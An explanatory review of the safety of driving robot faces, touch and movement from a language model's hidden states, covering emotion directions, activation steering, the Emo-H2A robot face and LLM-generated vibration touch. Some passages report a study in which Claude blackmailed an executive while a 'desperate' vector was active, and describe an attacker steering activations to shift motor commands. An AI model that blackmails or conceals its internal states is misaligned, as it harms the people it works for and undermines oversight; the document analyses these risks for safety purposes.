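# Safety of driving robot touch, force and distance from a language model's internal states

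## How a language model's internal state can reach a motor

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which word is likely to come next and adding one. Chatbots run on language models, and so do a growing number of robots, in which the model's output determines what the robot says, how its face moves or where its arm goes. In many of these robots, the model controls the motors through written instructions, such as a line of code that specifies a position and a speed. Other designs skip the written instructions and either use an emotion word from the model to select the movement or compute the motor command directly from numbers inside the model while it is still producing its reply.

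The difference matters most for machines that touch people or work close to them, in care, companionship and sex, because an error in a number can cause unwanted touch. Published work on emotional robots has so far used a model's internal numbers to control faces and its written output to control touch. Anyone assessing the risks of using internal numbers to control touch has to infer them from separate experiments on touch and on internal numbers.

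### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the list and those of earlier tokens to compute a change, then adds it to the list. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token.

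*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) examined Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 46 layers and 4,608 numbers in each hidden state. A hundred-token reply therefore produces more than 21 million hidden-state numbers. "Activation" is a broader term for any number the model computes internally while it runs, including those in hidden states. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

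### Reading a concept and adding it

A single entry in a hidden state rarely means anything a person could name, but combinations of entries often do. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea behind most work in this area. The hypothesis is that many concepts people recognise, such as sentiment or harmfulness, correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations.

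For example, suppose hidden states had three numbers instead of thousands. A researcher runs many sad passages through the model and finds that their hidden states average (4, 2, −5), while those of other passages average (1, 2, −1). The difference is (3, 0, −4), which has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0, −0.8), a direction of length one that stands for "sad".

Suppose a new sentence produces the hidden state (2, 1, −1). To measure how much "sad" it contains, the researcher multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the "sad" direction and adds the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + (−1) × (−0.8) = 2.0. This sum is a dot product, and taking it with a direction of length one is called projection. Projection doesn't change the model's behaviour. Activation steering changes it by adding or subtracting a multiple of the same direction. Adding three times the direction gives (3.8, 1, −3.4),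 whose projection is 5.0, and every later layer computes from the changed hidden state. Subtracting twice the direction from the original hidden state gives (0.8, 1, 0.6), whose projection is zero.

The reading is *a* = (*h* − *b*) · *v*, where *h* is a hidden state, *v* is a direction of length one and *b* is a baseline that does not depend on the input. Adding (*a*′ − *a*)*v* to *h* moves the reading to a chosen value *a*′. In the example, *b* is zero.

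The arithmetic isn't specific to sadness, and sentences about quick and slow movement could supply a direction for "fast" in the same way. Researchers have begun to steer the models that move robot arms. Reading and steering use the same vector, which is a problem for a robot. If a motor command is proportional to the projection, anything that pushes the hidden state along *v* also changes the motor command, from 2.0 to 5.0 in the example, whether or not the wording of the reply changes. The push could come from someone tampering with the activations or from an ordinary sentence that happens to shift the hidden state that way.

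*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes that a single direction cannot capture some concepts, such as the days of the week, which models represent on a circle. Karlekar and colleagues address the more common problem that a direction learned in one setting often fails in another. They explain that the direction may have picked up something that merely accompanied the concept in the training examples, such as a style of prompt, or that the model may encode the concept differently in different contexts. Their method learns one direction shared by all contexts and a correction for each context. The correction helps only when someone knows which context applies, and nobody is there to supply that label in a home or a bedroom.

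### Emotion directions and how well they hold up

Psychologists have long placed emotion words on two scales, valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from calm to excited). Several groups have looked for the same scales inside language models. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025; ICLR 2026) took neutral sentences rewritten to express several emotions, averaged the hidden states over each sentence, and computed the directions along which those averages varied most. The first direction looked like valence, with happiness and excitement at one end and anger and fear at the other, and only the fourth looked at all like arousal.

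The space carried over, imperfectly, to eight datasets of human writing, from Reddit comments to old German plays, and to three families of models. Simple classifiers in it identified the emotion of human-written text with 39 to 47 percent accuracy on average, depending on the model and on whether the text was English. That is better than chance but would be a poor basis for deciding how hard a robot should hold someone.

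Several language models represent valence in their hidden states. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the hidden states for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The main axis of the resulting vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with human valence ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma with 205,200 new stories and got 0.72. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports peaks of 0.76 and 0.83 for two smaller open models. In one, the valence scale was strong in early layers and collapsed later, while in the other it was absent early and emerged around the middle. A readout tuned to a certain layer of one model therefore can't be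 assumed to work in another.

Arousal is the less dependable of the two scales. Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 was about the same as the 0.66 in the Claude study, but it appeared only with the full list of 171 emotions and only in late layers, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated. In the two smaller models, the correlation depended on which model wrote the stories. It reached 0.45 with one model's stories and stayed below 0.21 with the other's. This is a problem for robot designers, who would naturally connect arousal to speed or force.

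Steering experiments test whether adding these directions to a model's hidden states changes its replies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, wrote 480 short descriptions of everyday events without emotion words and told a small Llama model to answer each one in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For each event they subtracted the average of the six hidden states from each of the six, which removes the event they have in common and leaves the emotion. They then deleted the instruction and added an emotion direction to layers 11 to 20. On a fresh set of events, 91.22 percent of the replies expressed the intended emotion, as classified by a second language model whose labels the team checked by hand. The rate was lowest for surprise, at 67.71 percent. A more targeted method, which changes only selected neurons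 and attention heads (small components within each layer), raised the overall rate to 99.65 percent.

The same steering gave different results on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. It worked more than 92 percent of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5 percent of the time for the other four emotions. Wang and colleagues suggest this is probably because safety training suppresses negative emotional output. That suppression would offer little protection in a robot whose motors take their commands from the steered layers, because the added vector is in the hidden state even when the text doesn't express the emotion.

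Other steering experiments, none of which drove a motor, changed more than the tone of a model's text. Reichman and colleagues trained a small network to shift the hidden states, then checked which emotion the model assigned to a text. For English text, Llama 3.1 8B chose the target emotion 9 percent of the time before steering and 83 percent after, though only 58 percent after when the target was anger. Sofroniew and colleagues found that applying a "hostile" vector to an activity made Claude markedly less inclined to choose it, while a "blissful" vector made it more inclined. The emotion vectors also affected how often the model engaged in blackmail and other misaligned behaviour.

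Such results do not support the idea that the model has moods for a robot to act out. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their findings do not imply any subjective experience, and *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) describes its subject as emotion expressed in text, as distinct from emotions of the model. In Claude, the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at the current token, which may be the user's or a story character's. They do not by themselves keep track of any one party's state. When a user writes that someone is breaking into the flat, the "afraid" vector rises. A robot that turned that reading into movement would act out the user's fear as if it were its own, and a fearful grip would be bad for a user who is already frightened.

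### Four routes from model to motor

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, audited 105 papers on robots and other agents that use language to act. They distinguish explicit interfaces, where language produces something like a program or a list of constraints that other software carries out, from learned policies, where language enters a trained network that generates the action. The contribution of language is harder to inspect separately in learned policies, because they link meaning and movement more tightly. Routes from model to motor can be sorted by what can be inspected before the robot moves.

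Written commands or code leave the most to inspect. In Code as Policies, one of the systems in the audit, the model writes a short program that calls ready-made functions for perception and control. A person can read this code, and a second program can check every number against a limit, refuse functions that are not on an approved list, or run the code in simulation. But Guo and colleagues warn against mistaking readability for correctness. One system they discuss can write a valid, solvable planning problem whose objects do not match the actual scene. Another can update its record of the world as if an action had worked, without observing the result. A clear command to rest a hand on someone's shoulder can still put the hand on their neck if the robot has misjudged where the shoulder is.

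An affect label is an emotion word or score that the model, or a classifier reading its text, outputs for other software to use. *Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists several talking robots, including FurChat and Nadine, that prompt a language model to attach an emotion tag or a bundle of gestures to a finished reply. If each tag triggers a fixed movement, an engineer can test every movement in advance, and a program can block any tag it does not recognise. Neither safeguard shows why the model chose one tag over another, for example "tender" over "calm".

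The advantage shrinks when the label is a number and the movement is not fixed. In *PAMoR* (2026), a network generates whole-body motion for a humanoid robot from a text prompt and a chosen pair of valence and arousal values. Anyone can read the two values, but the motion does not exist until the network generates it.

In an affective readout, software projects the model's hidden state onto emotion directions and sends the resulting coordinates, rather than a label, towards the motors. Liu and colleagues do this for a robot face at every token. A program can still record the coordinates, smooth them and cut off extreme values, but there is no sentence to read. Because the movement starts before the reply is complete, there is no finished text to check either. Names like "valence" can make the coordinates seem reassuring, but they are accurate only to the extent that the directions track what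 they are named after.

The remaining route is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) recounts that early VLAs wrote movements as special tokens in the model's output. Newer ones add a separate network, the action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements. Wulff and Cangelosi's *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied two of these, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, in which everything the action expert receives about the scene and the instruction arrives as activations from the vision-language model. Newer VLAs are therefore a case of direct coupling, like affective readouts, because activations set motor commands without first becoming text or a label.

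People can read the instruction given to a VLA, but it is a limited guide to the movement that follows. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions in recorded table-top tasks and measured how the actions predicted by two models changed. In both models, the actions changed a lot when the instruction was blank and most when "left" became "right". They changed comparatively little when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene. In GR00T, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the action but barely changed the overall pattern of activations, so a monitor that looks for unusual activations could miss a change that sends the arm the other way.

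Researchers can decode some of the information in a model's internal states. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the angle of the robot's wrist and its distance to an object in a VLA's activations, and editing them changed the model's behaviour. Designers can also reduce how much of the internal state is passed on. *LangForce* (2026) passes on the hidden states of 64 learned tokens, whereas π0 and GR00T typically pass on those of every input token. A monitor then has fewer numbers to record, but it still has no text to read.

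The best place to check a VLA is probably its output. In *TacWAM* (2026), a model that also predicts touch signals, each action is a target state for the robot to reach next, and a simple program can check that target against permitted positions and speeds before the motors receive it. The same check works on the other three routes because they also produce numbers for a motor. It covers where the robot is about to go and how fast, but not whether the person wants it there. Guo and colleagues point out more generally that readable intermediate steps do not guarantee collision avoidance or safe execution.

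### From a number to a touch

An actuator is a device that turns energy into movement, such as an electric motor in a joint or a pump that fills a soft chamber. A language model usually supplies a target rather than setting a motor's current directly. A controller, a simple loop that may run hundreds of times a second, then compares the target with a sensor reading and corrects the difference. The target may be a position, a speed, a force, or a distance to keep from someone's body. These are easy to confuse, and they fail in different ways. Suppose a position target lies two centimetres below the surface of a person's arm because the camera misjudged where the arm was. A stiff position controller will press harder and harder trying to reach it, whereas a force controller would stop increasing the force at its set value. Pressure is force divided by area, so ten newtons, about the weight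 of a one-kilogram bag of flour, produces 10 kilopascals under ten square centimetres of palm and 100 under a fingertip of one square centimetre. Speed matters at impact because doubling it quadruples the energy of the moving part.

Touch sensors help, but they give only partial information. *TacWAM* treats its touch data as signals related to force and deformation, without assuming that they capture the full physical state. For affectionate touch, *Robotic Affection* (2026) proposes dividing the work among specialised models that share their internal states with one another. One model would produce force and movement, while others would handle sensing and planning. The design is still open.

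In a factory, contact between a robot and a person is usually an accident. Fences keep people out, or sensors slow the machine as someone approaches, and an unexpected touch is a good reason to stop. A close-contact setting is one where touch or nearness is the purpose, such as bodily care, comfort or sex, so a rule against contact would forbid the task. Stopping can also be unsafe, because an arm that freezes while holding someone keeps holding them. The person may be lying down, undressed or unable to move away, and the contact may last for minutes, on parts of the body that an industrial robot should never reach.

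Force is also a poor guide to harm in these settings. Contact limits cap the force or pressure on each part of the body, which can prevent bruises and more serious injuries. But a touch far below those limits can still be unwanted, even if the person wanted it a minute ago.

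## A robot face driven from hidden states, token by token

The clearest published case of direct coupling is a robot head, which cannot touch anyone. Liu and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology built a face with 29 small motors under silicone skin. An onboard computer runs Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model with about half a billion weights. After each token, other software estimates an emotion from the model's hidden state and adjusts the face to match. The team calls this approach Emo-H2A, short for "hidden-to-actuation".

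### Emotion scales made from output words

Liu and colleagues took their emotion directions from the model's output vocabulary, whereas other groups have found them by running a model on large numbers of emotional passages. A language model stores a list of numbers, here called an output vector, for each token it can produce. It scores each candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of that token's output vector and the final hidden state.

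To decide which tokens counted as emotional, the team used a published lexicon of human ratings for valence, arousal and dominance (how much control a word suggests). For valence, they picked the 50 most pleasant and the 50 most unpleasant words that the model stores as single tokens. The valence direction is the difference between the two groups' average output vectors, scaled to length one:

*v* = (*m*₊ − *m*₋) / |*m*₊ − *m*₋|

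Here *m*₊ is the average for the pleasant words, *m*₋ is the average for the unpleasant ones, and the bars stand for length. The same method gives directions for arousal and dominance. It requires no training, and the team runs it once for each model.

While the robot replies, the software projects each new hidden state *h* onto these directions:

*z* = clip(*s* × (*v* · *h*/|*h*|) + *b*, −1, 1)

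Dividing *h* by its length keeps the reading from changing just because hidden states are larger at some positions in the text. The numbers *s* and *b* stretch and shift the result to fit the lexicon's scale of −1 to 1. Liu and colleagues chose both in advance using a small set of sentences. The clip turns anything above 1 into 1 and below −1 into −1.

The vector *v* is built from output vectors, and the dot product of *h* with a word's output vector is that word's score. So *v* · *h* is proportional to the average score of the 50 pleasant words minus the average score of the 50 unpleasant ones. The valence reading therefore measures how strongly the model's scores for the next word favour pleasant words over unpleasant ones. It also reflects words that scored well but never appeared in the reply. Even so, the reading is much closer to the text than the phrase "hidden state" suggests.

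The directions agree fairly well with human ratings of single words. On 300 held-out words, correlations across six language models ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 for valence and from 0.65 to 0.83 for arousal. The robot's model scored 0.84 for valence but only 0.67 for arousal. Directions built from Chinese words worked about as well. But this test used the words' stored output vectors, so it gives little evidence of how accurate the readings are during a conversation.

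### From a reading to a motor position

Only valence and arousal reach the motors. The software also calculates dominance, but Liu and colleagues left it out of the face, partly because people usually convey it through posture. The two remaining numbers mark a point on a plane, which also holds 13 fixed reference points. Each reference point belongs to one of seven expressions: neutral, happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger. The closer the reading is to a reference point, the more weight that point gets:

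*w*ⱼ = (1/*d*ⱼ) / (1/*d*₁ + … + 1/*d*₁₃)

Here *d*ⱼ is the squared distance from the reading to reference point *j*. If several reference points share an expression, that expression's weight is the sum of theirs. The weights are never negative and sum to 1.

The team had already posed the robot in each of the seven expressions and recorded every motor's position as a fraction of its range of motion. Each motor's target is the weighted average of its seven recorded positions. The software smooths the targets over time, limits how quickly they change, converts them into angles and sends them to the motors.

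The table shows these steps for one token. All the numbers are invented, the hidden state has three entries instead of hundreds, and the plane has three reference points instead of 13.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the hidden state by its length | (2, −1, 2) / 3 | (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) |
| Read valence | direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) gives 0.33; then 1.2 × 0.33 + 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Read arousal | direction (0, 0, 1) gives 0.67; then 0.6 × 0.67 − 0.2 | 0.2 |
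| Find squared distances | happiness at (0.8, 0.3), neutral at (0.1, −0.1), surprise at (0.4, 0.9) | 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 |
| Turn distances into weights | 10, 4 and 2, each divided by 16 | 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 |
| Blend one mouth motor | 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Smooth | 60 percent new target, 40 percent previous position of 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Convert to an angle | 0.65 of a 40-degree range | 26 degrees |

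The corner of the mouth rises a little, and the process repeats for the next token. In the real robot, all the steps after the language model's computation together take 0.7 milliseconds per token.

### Does the face follow its commands?

In the main test, Liu and colleagues had the model write 20 replies and filmed the robot acting them out. They measured the robot's expressions with software that estimates valence and arousal from video of human faces, after adjusting its readings to the robot's scale. They then looked for moments when the commanded valence changed by more than 0.3, or the commanded arousal by more than 0.2, within two seconds. The filmed face moved in the same direction for 87.5 percent of the valence changes and 69.6 percent of the arousal changes, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Because there were so few replies, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide,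 at 77 to 96 percent for valence and 57 to 82 percent for arousal.

The robot also acted out the same replies in four other ways. In two, it held a single expression for the whole reply. In the third, it changed expression at turning points in the text, and in the fourth, it played Emo-H2A's commands in random order. None of the four did better than chance on valence.

These results are weaker evidence for Emo-H2A than they look, because the commands used as the standard came from Emo-H2A itself. The other systems never received those commands, so their faces couldn't be expected to follow them. The results show that the motors and skin reproduce the readings fairly well, but they can't show whether the readings were right.

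The team also ran the recorded commands through the blending and smoothing software again without the robot or the camera, and got 84.4 percent for valence and 67.7 percent for arousal. Most of the errors therefore seem to arise in software, before any motor moves. The software loses about a third of the larger changes in arousal between the reading and the motor target.

### What direct coupling gains

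Speed is the most obvious argument for reading hidden states. Emo-H2A first moved the face after 0.96 seconds, while the three rival systems took 9.9, 26.5 and 93.5 seconds on the same computer with the same language model.

Much of that gap comes from the set-up. The rival systems had to wait while a four-core processor without a separate graphics chip generated the whole reply, and only then asked a language model for a label or a plan of expressions. In their original form, these systems were much faster in conversation. In *Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models* (Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 chose an emotion by writing a single digit, which fitted into a pause of about a second. The conversational version of *Xpress* (Antony, Stiber and Huang, 2025) chooses an emotion together with the reply, and reconsiders the robot's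 expression every five words while the user is talking. *Fluid-Xpress* uses a separate fast loop to keep the face moving while the language model generates its answer. A robot can therefore react quickly without access to hidden states.

Emo-H2A is more likely to be the quickest way to change expression within a sentence. The storytelling version of Xpress also plans changes within a text, but it takes about seven minutes to prepare a 500-word story, so Antony and colleagues generated the faces in advance.

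People seem to like a face that follows the sentence. Liu and colleagues showed silent videos to 20 viewers, who read each sentence before watching the robot act it out. For sentences whose emotion changed partway through, viewers chose Emo-H2A's face as the best match 83.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.5 percent for the same movements in random order and 5 percent for a fixed expression. In a separate task, they correctly named the intended expression in 85.5 percent of Emo-H2A's videos and 90.5 percent of videos of hand-tuned faces. The preference test favored Emo-H2A, though, because a fixed face cannot match a sentence that changes. It also left out the rival systems, and nobody in the study talked to the robot.

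Nobody heard the robot speak either, because Liu and colleagues have not yet synchronised its face with speech. They expect some difficulty, since the mouth has to form words and show emotion at the same time. Adding speech would also weaken the speed argument for direct coupling, because a fast computer can write a reply much sooner than a robot can say it. To match the face to the voice, the software would have to store the motor commands and release them as the words are spoken. Another program could check both the text and the commands in the meantime, so the extra speed of direct coupling would matter mainly at the very start of a reply.

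Developers of speech models have already had to choose between speed and checking. Qwen2.5-Omni, a talking model from the same family as the one in the robot, has one part that writes text and another that produces the voice. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the voice part received internal representations directly from the text part. In its successor, Qwen3-Omni, the voice part still receives representations of sound and images, but no longer those of the text. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), one benefit is that safety filters and other programs can now change the text before the voice part speaks it. A check like this would matter more for a robot's hand than for its voice.

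Another argument for direct coupling is that a body that displays what the model is computing should be harder to misread than one that performs a chosen emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly suggest monitoring emotion vectors while a model is in use, so that a strong reading of desperation or anger could prompt extra checks or human review. They also warn that training a model not to express emotion might teach it to conceal its internal states. In one of their tests, Claude wrote a carefully professional email to blackmail an executive while the "desperate" vector was strongly active. Displaying that activity could have alerted someone reading the email.

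Emo-H2A's face would probably have shown them little. It shows only valence and arousal, both taken from the model's scores for the next word, and in a professional email those scores would favour professional words. Sofroniew and colleagues took their reading from about two-thirds of the way through the model. A face connected to those earlier layers might reveal more, but it could also mislead. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that a one-line instruction, such as telling a model to stay calm, could greatly change the emotional style of its replies, and it distinguishes how a model represents an emotion from how it expresses one. An angry face beside a calm reply could mean that the model has recognised the user's anger, but an onlooker couldn't tell whether that was the reason. A log or a warning light would give a carer the same information without moving anything.

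### Whose emotion the face shows

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether the readings respond to a situation or only to individual words. They prepared 200 sets of three short texts, based on a collection of sarcastic remarks. Each text had a sentence of context followed by a quotation. In an invented example, someone whose train has been cancelled says "This is going well", someone whose train is early says the same, and someone whose train has been cancelled says "This is going badly".

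At the end of the text, valence was on average 0.19 lower for the sarcastic remark than for the identical sincere one. In 81.5 percent of the sets, the sarcastic remark's valence was within 0.15 of the openly negative remark's. Valence also fell by an average of 0.22 at the positive word ("well" in the example). Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model, gave similar results.

Context does affect the reading, but the effect is small. A change of 0.19 would have been too slight to count in the test of the filmed face. The change also doesn't prove that the model detected the sarcasm, since bad news in the first sentence could lower the readings for whatever follows. Sofroniew and colleagues saw this kind of carry-over in Claude. They gave it two messages with identical sentences about an anniversary party, one from a user whose marriage had been going well and one from a user whose marriage had been hard.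 In the later layers, the "happy" reading stayed lower in the second message even while the model was reading about the party. Telling the two explanations apart would take a fourth kind of text, in which someone in a bad situation says something positive and means it. Care robots will meet many people like this, such as patients in pain who are honestly glad to have company.

The sarcasm test also suggests that Emo-H2A's readings, like the emotion vectors in Claude, track other people's emotions, since the quoted remarks came from strangers in a text. The same will happen when a robot reads a novel aloud, plays a character or talks to someone in distress.

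Some of the confusion may be avoidable. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions in Claude for the speaker's emotion and the other party's, almost at right angles to each other. Timing also helps, because readings at the last token before Claude's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with those during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. Emo-H2A moves the face according to the tokens of the robot's own reply, so it should pick up less of the user's mood than a system that reads the user's messages.

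But replies are often about other people. When Claude read about two people with different emotions, a word that referred back to one of them, even just "her", reactivated the representation of that person's emotion in the later layers. Emo-H2A uses a different model and different directions, but its reliance on scores for the next word suggests that it would also pick up other people's emotions. When the model is about to write "furious", unpleasant words will score higher whether the robot, the user or the user's father is furious.

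Sometimes the reading doesn't match any emotion that anyone has expressed. In one message that Sofroniew and colleagues tested, a cheerful user says that the pain has gone after 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and asks for more. The "terrified" reading rose in the later layers. That reading is correct as an assessment of the situation, and an alarmed face might even help.

Role-play adds another difficulty. In *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of the evidence for feeling-like states in language models, Williams (2026) notes that the vectors active when Claude expresses sadness in its ordinary voice are also active when a user asks it to play a sad character. Williams suggests that these vectors may be closer to beliefs about someone's emotion, or to acting, than to an emotion of the model's own. Williams considers the question open but argues that it matters for safety, because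 the triggers for dangerous behaviour and the remedies would differ depending on the answer. If the vectors reflect acting, a user could change the readings, and the movement of any motor connected to them, just by asking for a cruel character.

Software might be able to detect when the model is telling a story. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of a small Gemma model down into components and compared its ordinary voice, four characters it was told to play, and characters in stories it wrote. The story characters lacked the components typical of the ordinary voice, so a program could perhaps look for those components and keep the robot still when they are missing. Role-play would be harder to detect, because the played characters kept many of those components.

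The same study found that role-play and storytelling shared an immersive mode. This mode sometimes switched on in ordinary conversation when the user expressed strong emotion, and the replies became bizarre and theatrical. Gemma entered the mode at once, while a Llama model drifted into it over several turns. This is worrying for robots that comfort people, because a robot with a face connected to such a model might start overacting when someone is most upset.

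### Why a face can tolerate errors that a hand cannot

Emo-H2A keeps each motor's target between the lowest and highest positions recorded for that motor in the seven expressions, whatever the hidden state contains, because its weights are never negative and add up to 1. The final clip to the range from 0 to 1 is only a backup.

In the invented example, suppose an attacker steers the hidden state so strongly that it points exactly along the valence direction. The projection becomes 1, which gives a valence reading of 1.3, and the clip cuts that to 1. Arousal falls to −0.2. After blending, the mouth motor's target rises from 0.75 to 0.76. Steering just as strongly in the opposite direction lowers it to 0.58. The attacker can change the mixture of expressions but can't move the face outside the range of the presets.

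This protection works because any mixture of two ordinary expressions is another harmless expression. Halfway between a neutral face and a smile, for example, is a small smile. But a mixture of two safe hand positions can be dangerous. If one preset rests a robot's hand on someone's left shoulder and another rests it on the right, both are gentle and within the motor's limits, but the average of the two positions is at the person's throat. The limits on a face's motors also don't depend on where anyone is standing, whereas a hand position that was safe a moment ago can become a hard push when the person leans forward.

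A wrong expression is also brief and easy to ignore, though it still affects people. Mishra and colleagues had 47 people play a card-sorting game with a robot head that showed the emotion GPT-3.5 had chosen, an opposite emotion or no emotion. Players rated the robot as more human-like and more appropriate when its expressions matched GPT-3.5's choice, and they also scored better. Antony and colleagues heard complaints even about expressions that mostly suited the conversation. One participant said the robot's face changed "a bit too timely", and another saw far too much emotion in response to a remark about food. Such problems are irritating in a face, but a hand that tightened and loosened with each shift in a sentence could frighten or hurt someone before the next token corrected it.

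Liu and colleagues warn that showing an internal state immediately can be socially inappropriate, because people often soften, delay or suppress what they express. Emo-H2A can't yet do any of this on purpose. The team plans to add an optional stage between the reading and the motors, with a limit on how strongly a reading can change the face, a way to delay an expression, and an off switch.

All three would be worth having in a robot that touches people, but they would help less there than they do with a face. Holding a command back would leave time to check the reply, but it would sacrifice the speed that was the main reason for using hidden states. If someone switches the readings off, a face can return to neutral, but a hand supporting a person's weight would still have to let go safely with no reading to guide it.

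## Robot touch generated from a language model's emotional output

Unlike Emo-H2A, the published systems that use a language model to choose how a touch should feel rely on the model's written output, such as a description, a program or an emotion label. They give some idea of how well a model can turn an emotion into a touch. Their problems would remain if activations replaced the written output.

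### From a prompt to a vibration pattern

For *Touched by ChatGPT*, Ren and Belpaeme (2025) built a sleeve for the upper arm with 25 small vibration motors in a five-by-five grid about 6 centimetres across. A small computer switches each motor on and off very quickly. The longer a motor stays on in each cycle, the stronger the vibration feels. Ren and Belpaeme treat the vibrations as messages from a robot, although no robot hand touched anyone.

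Ren and Belpaeme generated each pattern with two prompts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In the first, they asked how a given emotion or gesture would show up as pressure on the grid, including how the pressure would spread, build up and fade. In the second, they supplied that analysis and asked for a Python program that calculates the strength of every motor over ten seconds. For "calm", the model might describe a light pressure drifting across the arm, and the program might strengthen one column of motors while weakening the next. The program creates a file that the sleeve plays. They did this for ten emotional messages (two of them, comfort and a bid for attention, are not strictly emotions) and for six gestures: hold, pat, poke, rub, tap and tickle.

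Anyone can read the analysis and object if it sounds aggressive. The program is harder to follow, and the finished file is a table of numbers that few people could recognise as a pat or a poke. Because the whole file exists before the touch begins, a simple check can still cap every number in it.

The hardware also limits the harm, because these motors can only vibrate and a wrong number can at worst produce a strong buzz. The prompts are about pressure, though, and a device that presses on the arm could use the same file. Someone would then have to decide how many newtons "full strength" means, which can't be determined from the model's concept of calm or anger.

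### What wearers recognised

Thirty-two people tried the sleeve on a university campus. After each emotional pattern, they rated its arousal and valence from 1 to 10, then picked one of the ten messages. Random guessing would be correct 10 percent of the time.

| Intended message | Correct answers (%) | Average arousal | Average valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 68.8 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| Calm | 37.5 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
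| Fear | 31.2 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Attention | 31.2 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Sadness | 28.1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Comfort | 25.0 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Surprise | 25.0 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Happiness | 21.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Disgust | 21.9 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Confusion | 12.5 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Overall, participants chose correctly 30.3 percent of the time. Excluding anger, the average was 26 percent.

The arousal ratings cover most of the scale, but every average valence rating except anger's falls between 4.3 and 5.8. On average, wearers rated the comfort pattern only about one point more pleasant than the fear pattern. Ratings of the fear pattern varied so much (a standard deviation of 2.8) that some wearers must have found it fairly pleasant.

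Researchers have been able to read valence from a language model's internal states more reliably than arousal. If a robot turned both readings into vibration, wearers would therefore clearly feel the poor arousal reading but barely notice the fairly good valence reading. This is an inference, since the sleeve used no hidden states, and a warm or stroking device might convey pleasantness better.

The ratings also suggest which messages are easy to mix up. Fear and disgust have almost the same arousal and valence, as do calm and comfort, while happiness, surprise and attention all have an arousal of 5.3. Most participants said that confusion and disgust were the hardest to recognise. Gestures were somewhat easier. Participants correctly identified tickling 65.6 percent of the time and both holding and rubbing 53.1 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent expected by chance. They recognised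 pats, pokes and taps only 31 to 34 percent of the time and often mistook one for another. Ren and Belpaeme suspect that the grid is too small to convey the difference. Mistaking a comforting pat for a poke would matter more with a robot hand.

Ren and Belpaeme conclude that their participants did about as well as human strangers, who scored 37.5 percent in earlier research, but the statistics do not support this. They tested only whether the sleeve's score was higher than the strangers' score, and it was lower (*t* = −2.99). A test for a difference in either direction would have found the sleeve significantly worse.

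In *Touch Speaks, Sound Feels* (2025), Ren and Belpaeme recorded 28 people expressing emotions and gestures by touching the arm of Pepper, a humanoid robot. They converted a typical recording of each emotion and gesture into vibrations for a similar sleeve, and also recorded the sound of the touches. Thirty-two Chinese participants recognised more of these emotions and gestures when they felt the vibration and heard the sound together than with either alone. Even vibrations copied from human touch seem to need some context, and a robot in a dark bedroom may be able to provide very little.

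### Touches that read differently in another culture

In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025), Ren and Belpaeme asked three OpenAI models to describe touches between the elbow and the hand that would express 12 emotions. The prompts specified a Chinese setting, a Belgian setting or no culture. Ninety people read the descriptions and imagined the touch rather than feeling it, then named the emotion and judged whether the touch was appropriate.

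When the culture in the prompt matched the reader's, people recognised six emotions more often than chance (7.7 percent): anger, fear, surprise, love, gratitude and sympathy. Belgian readers identified anger in 59.3 percent of the descriptions written for Belgium but in only 18.5 percent of those written for China. Chinese readers identified it in 50 percent of the Chinese descriptions and 31.5 percent of the Belgian ones.

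When readers misinterpreted a touch, they tended to see it as more intimate than intended. Even with matching cultures, they most often took touches meant as happiness or sadness for love. A care robot that expressed sympathy for someone's bad day through a sad expression and touch could seem to be making an advance.

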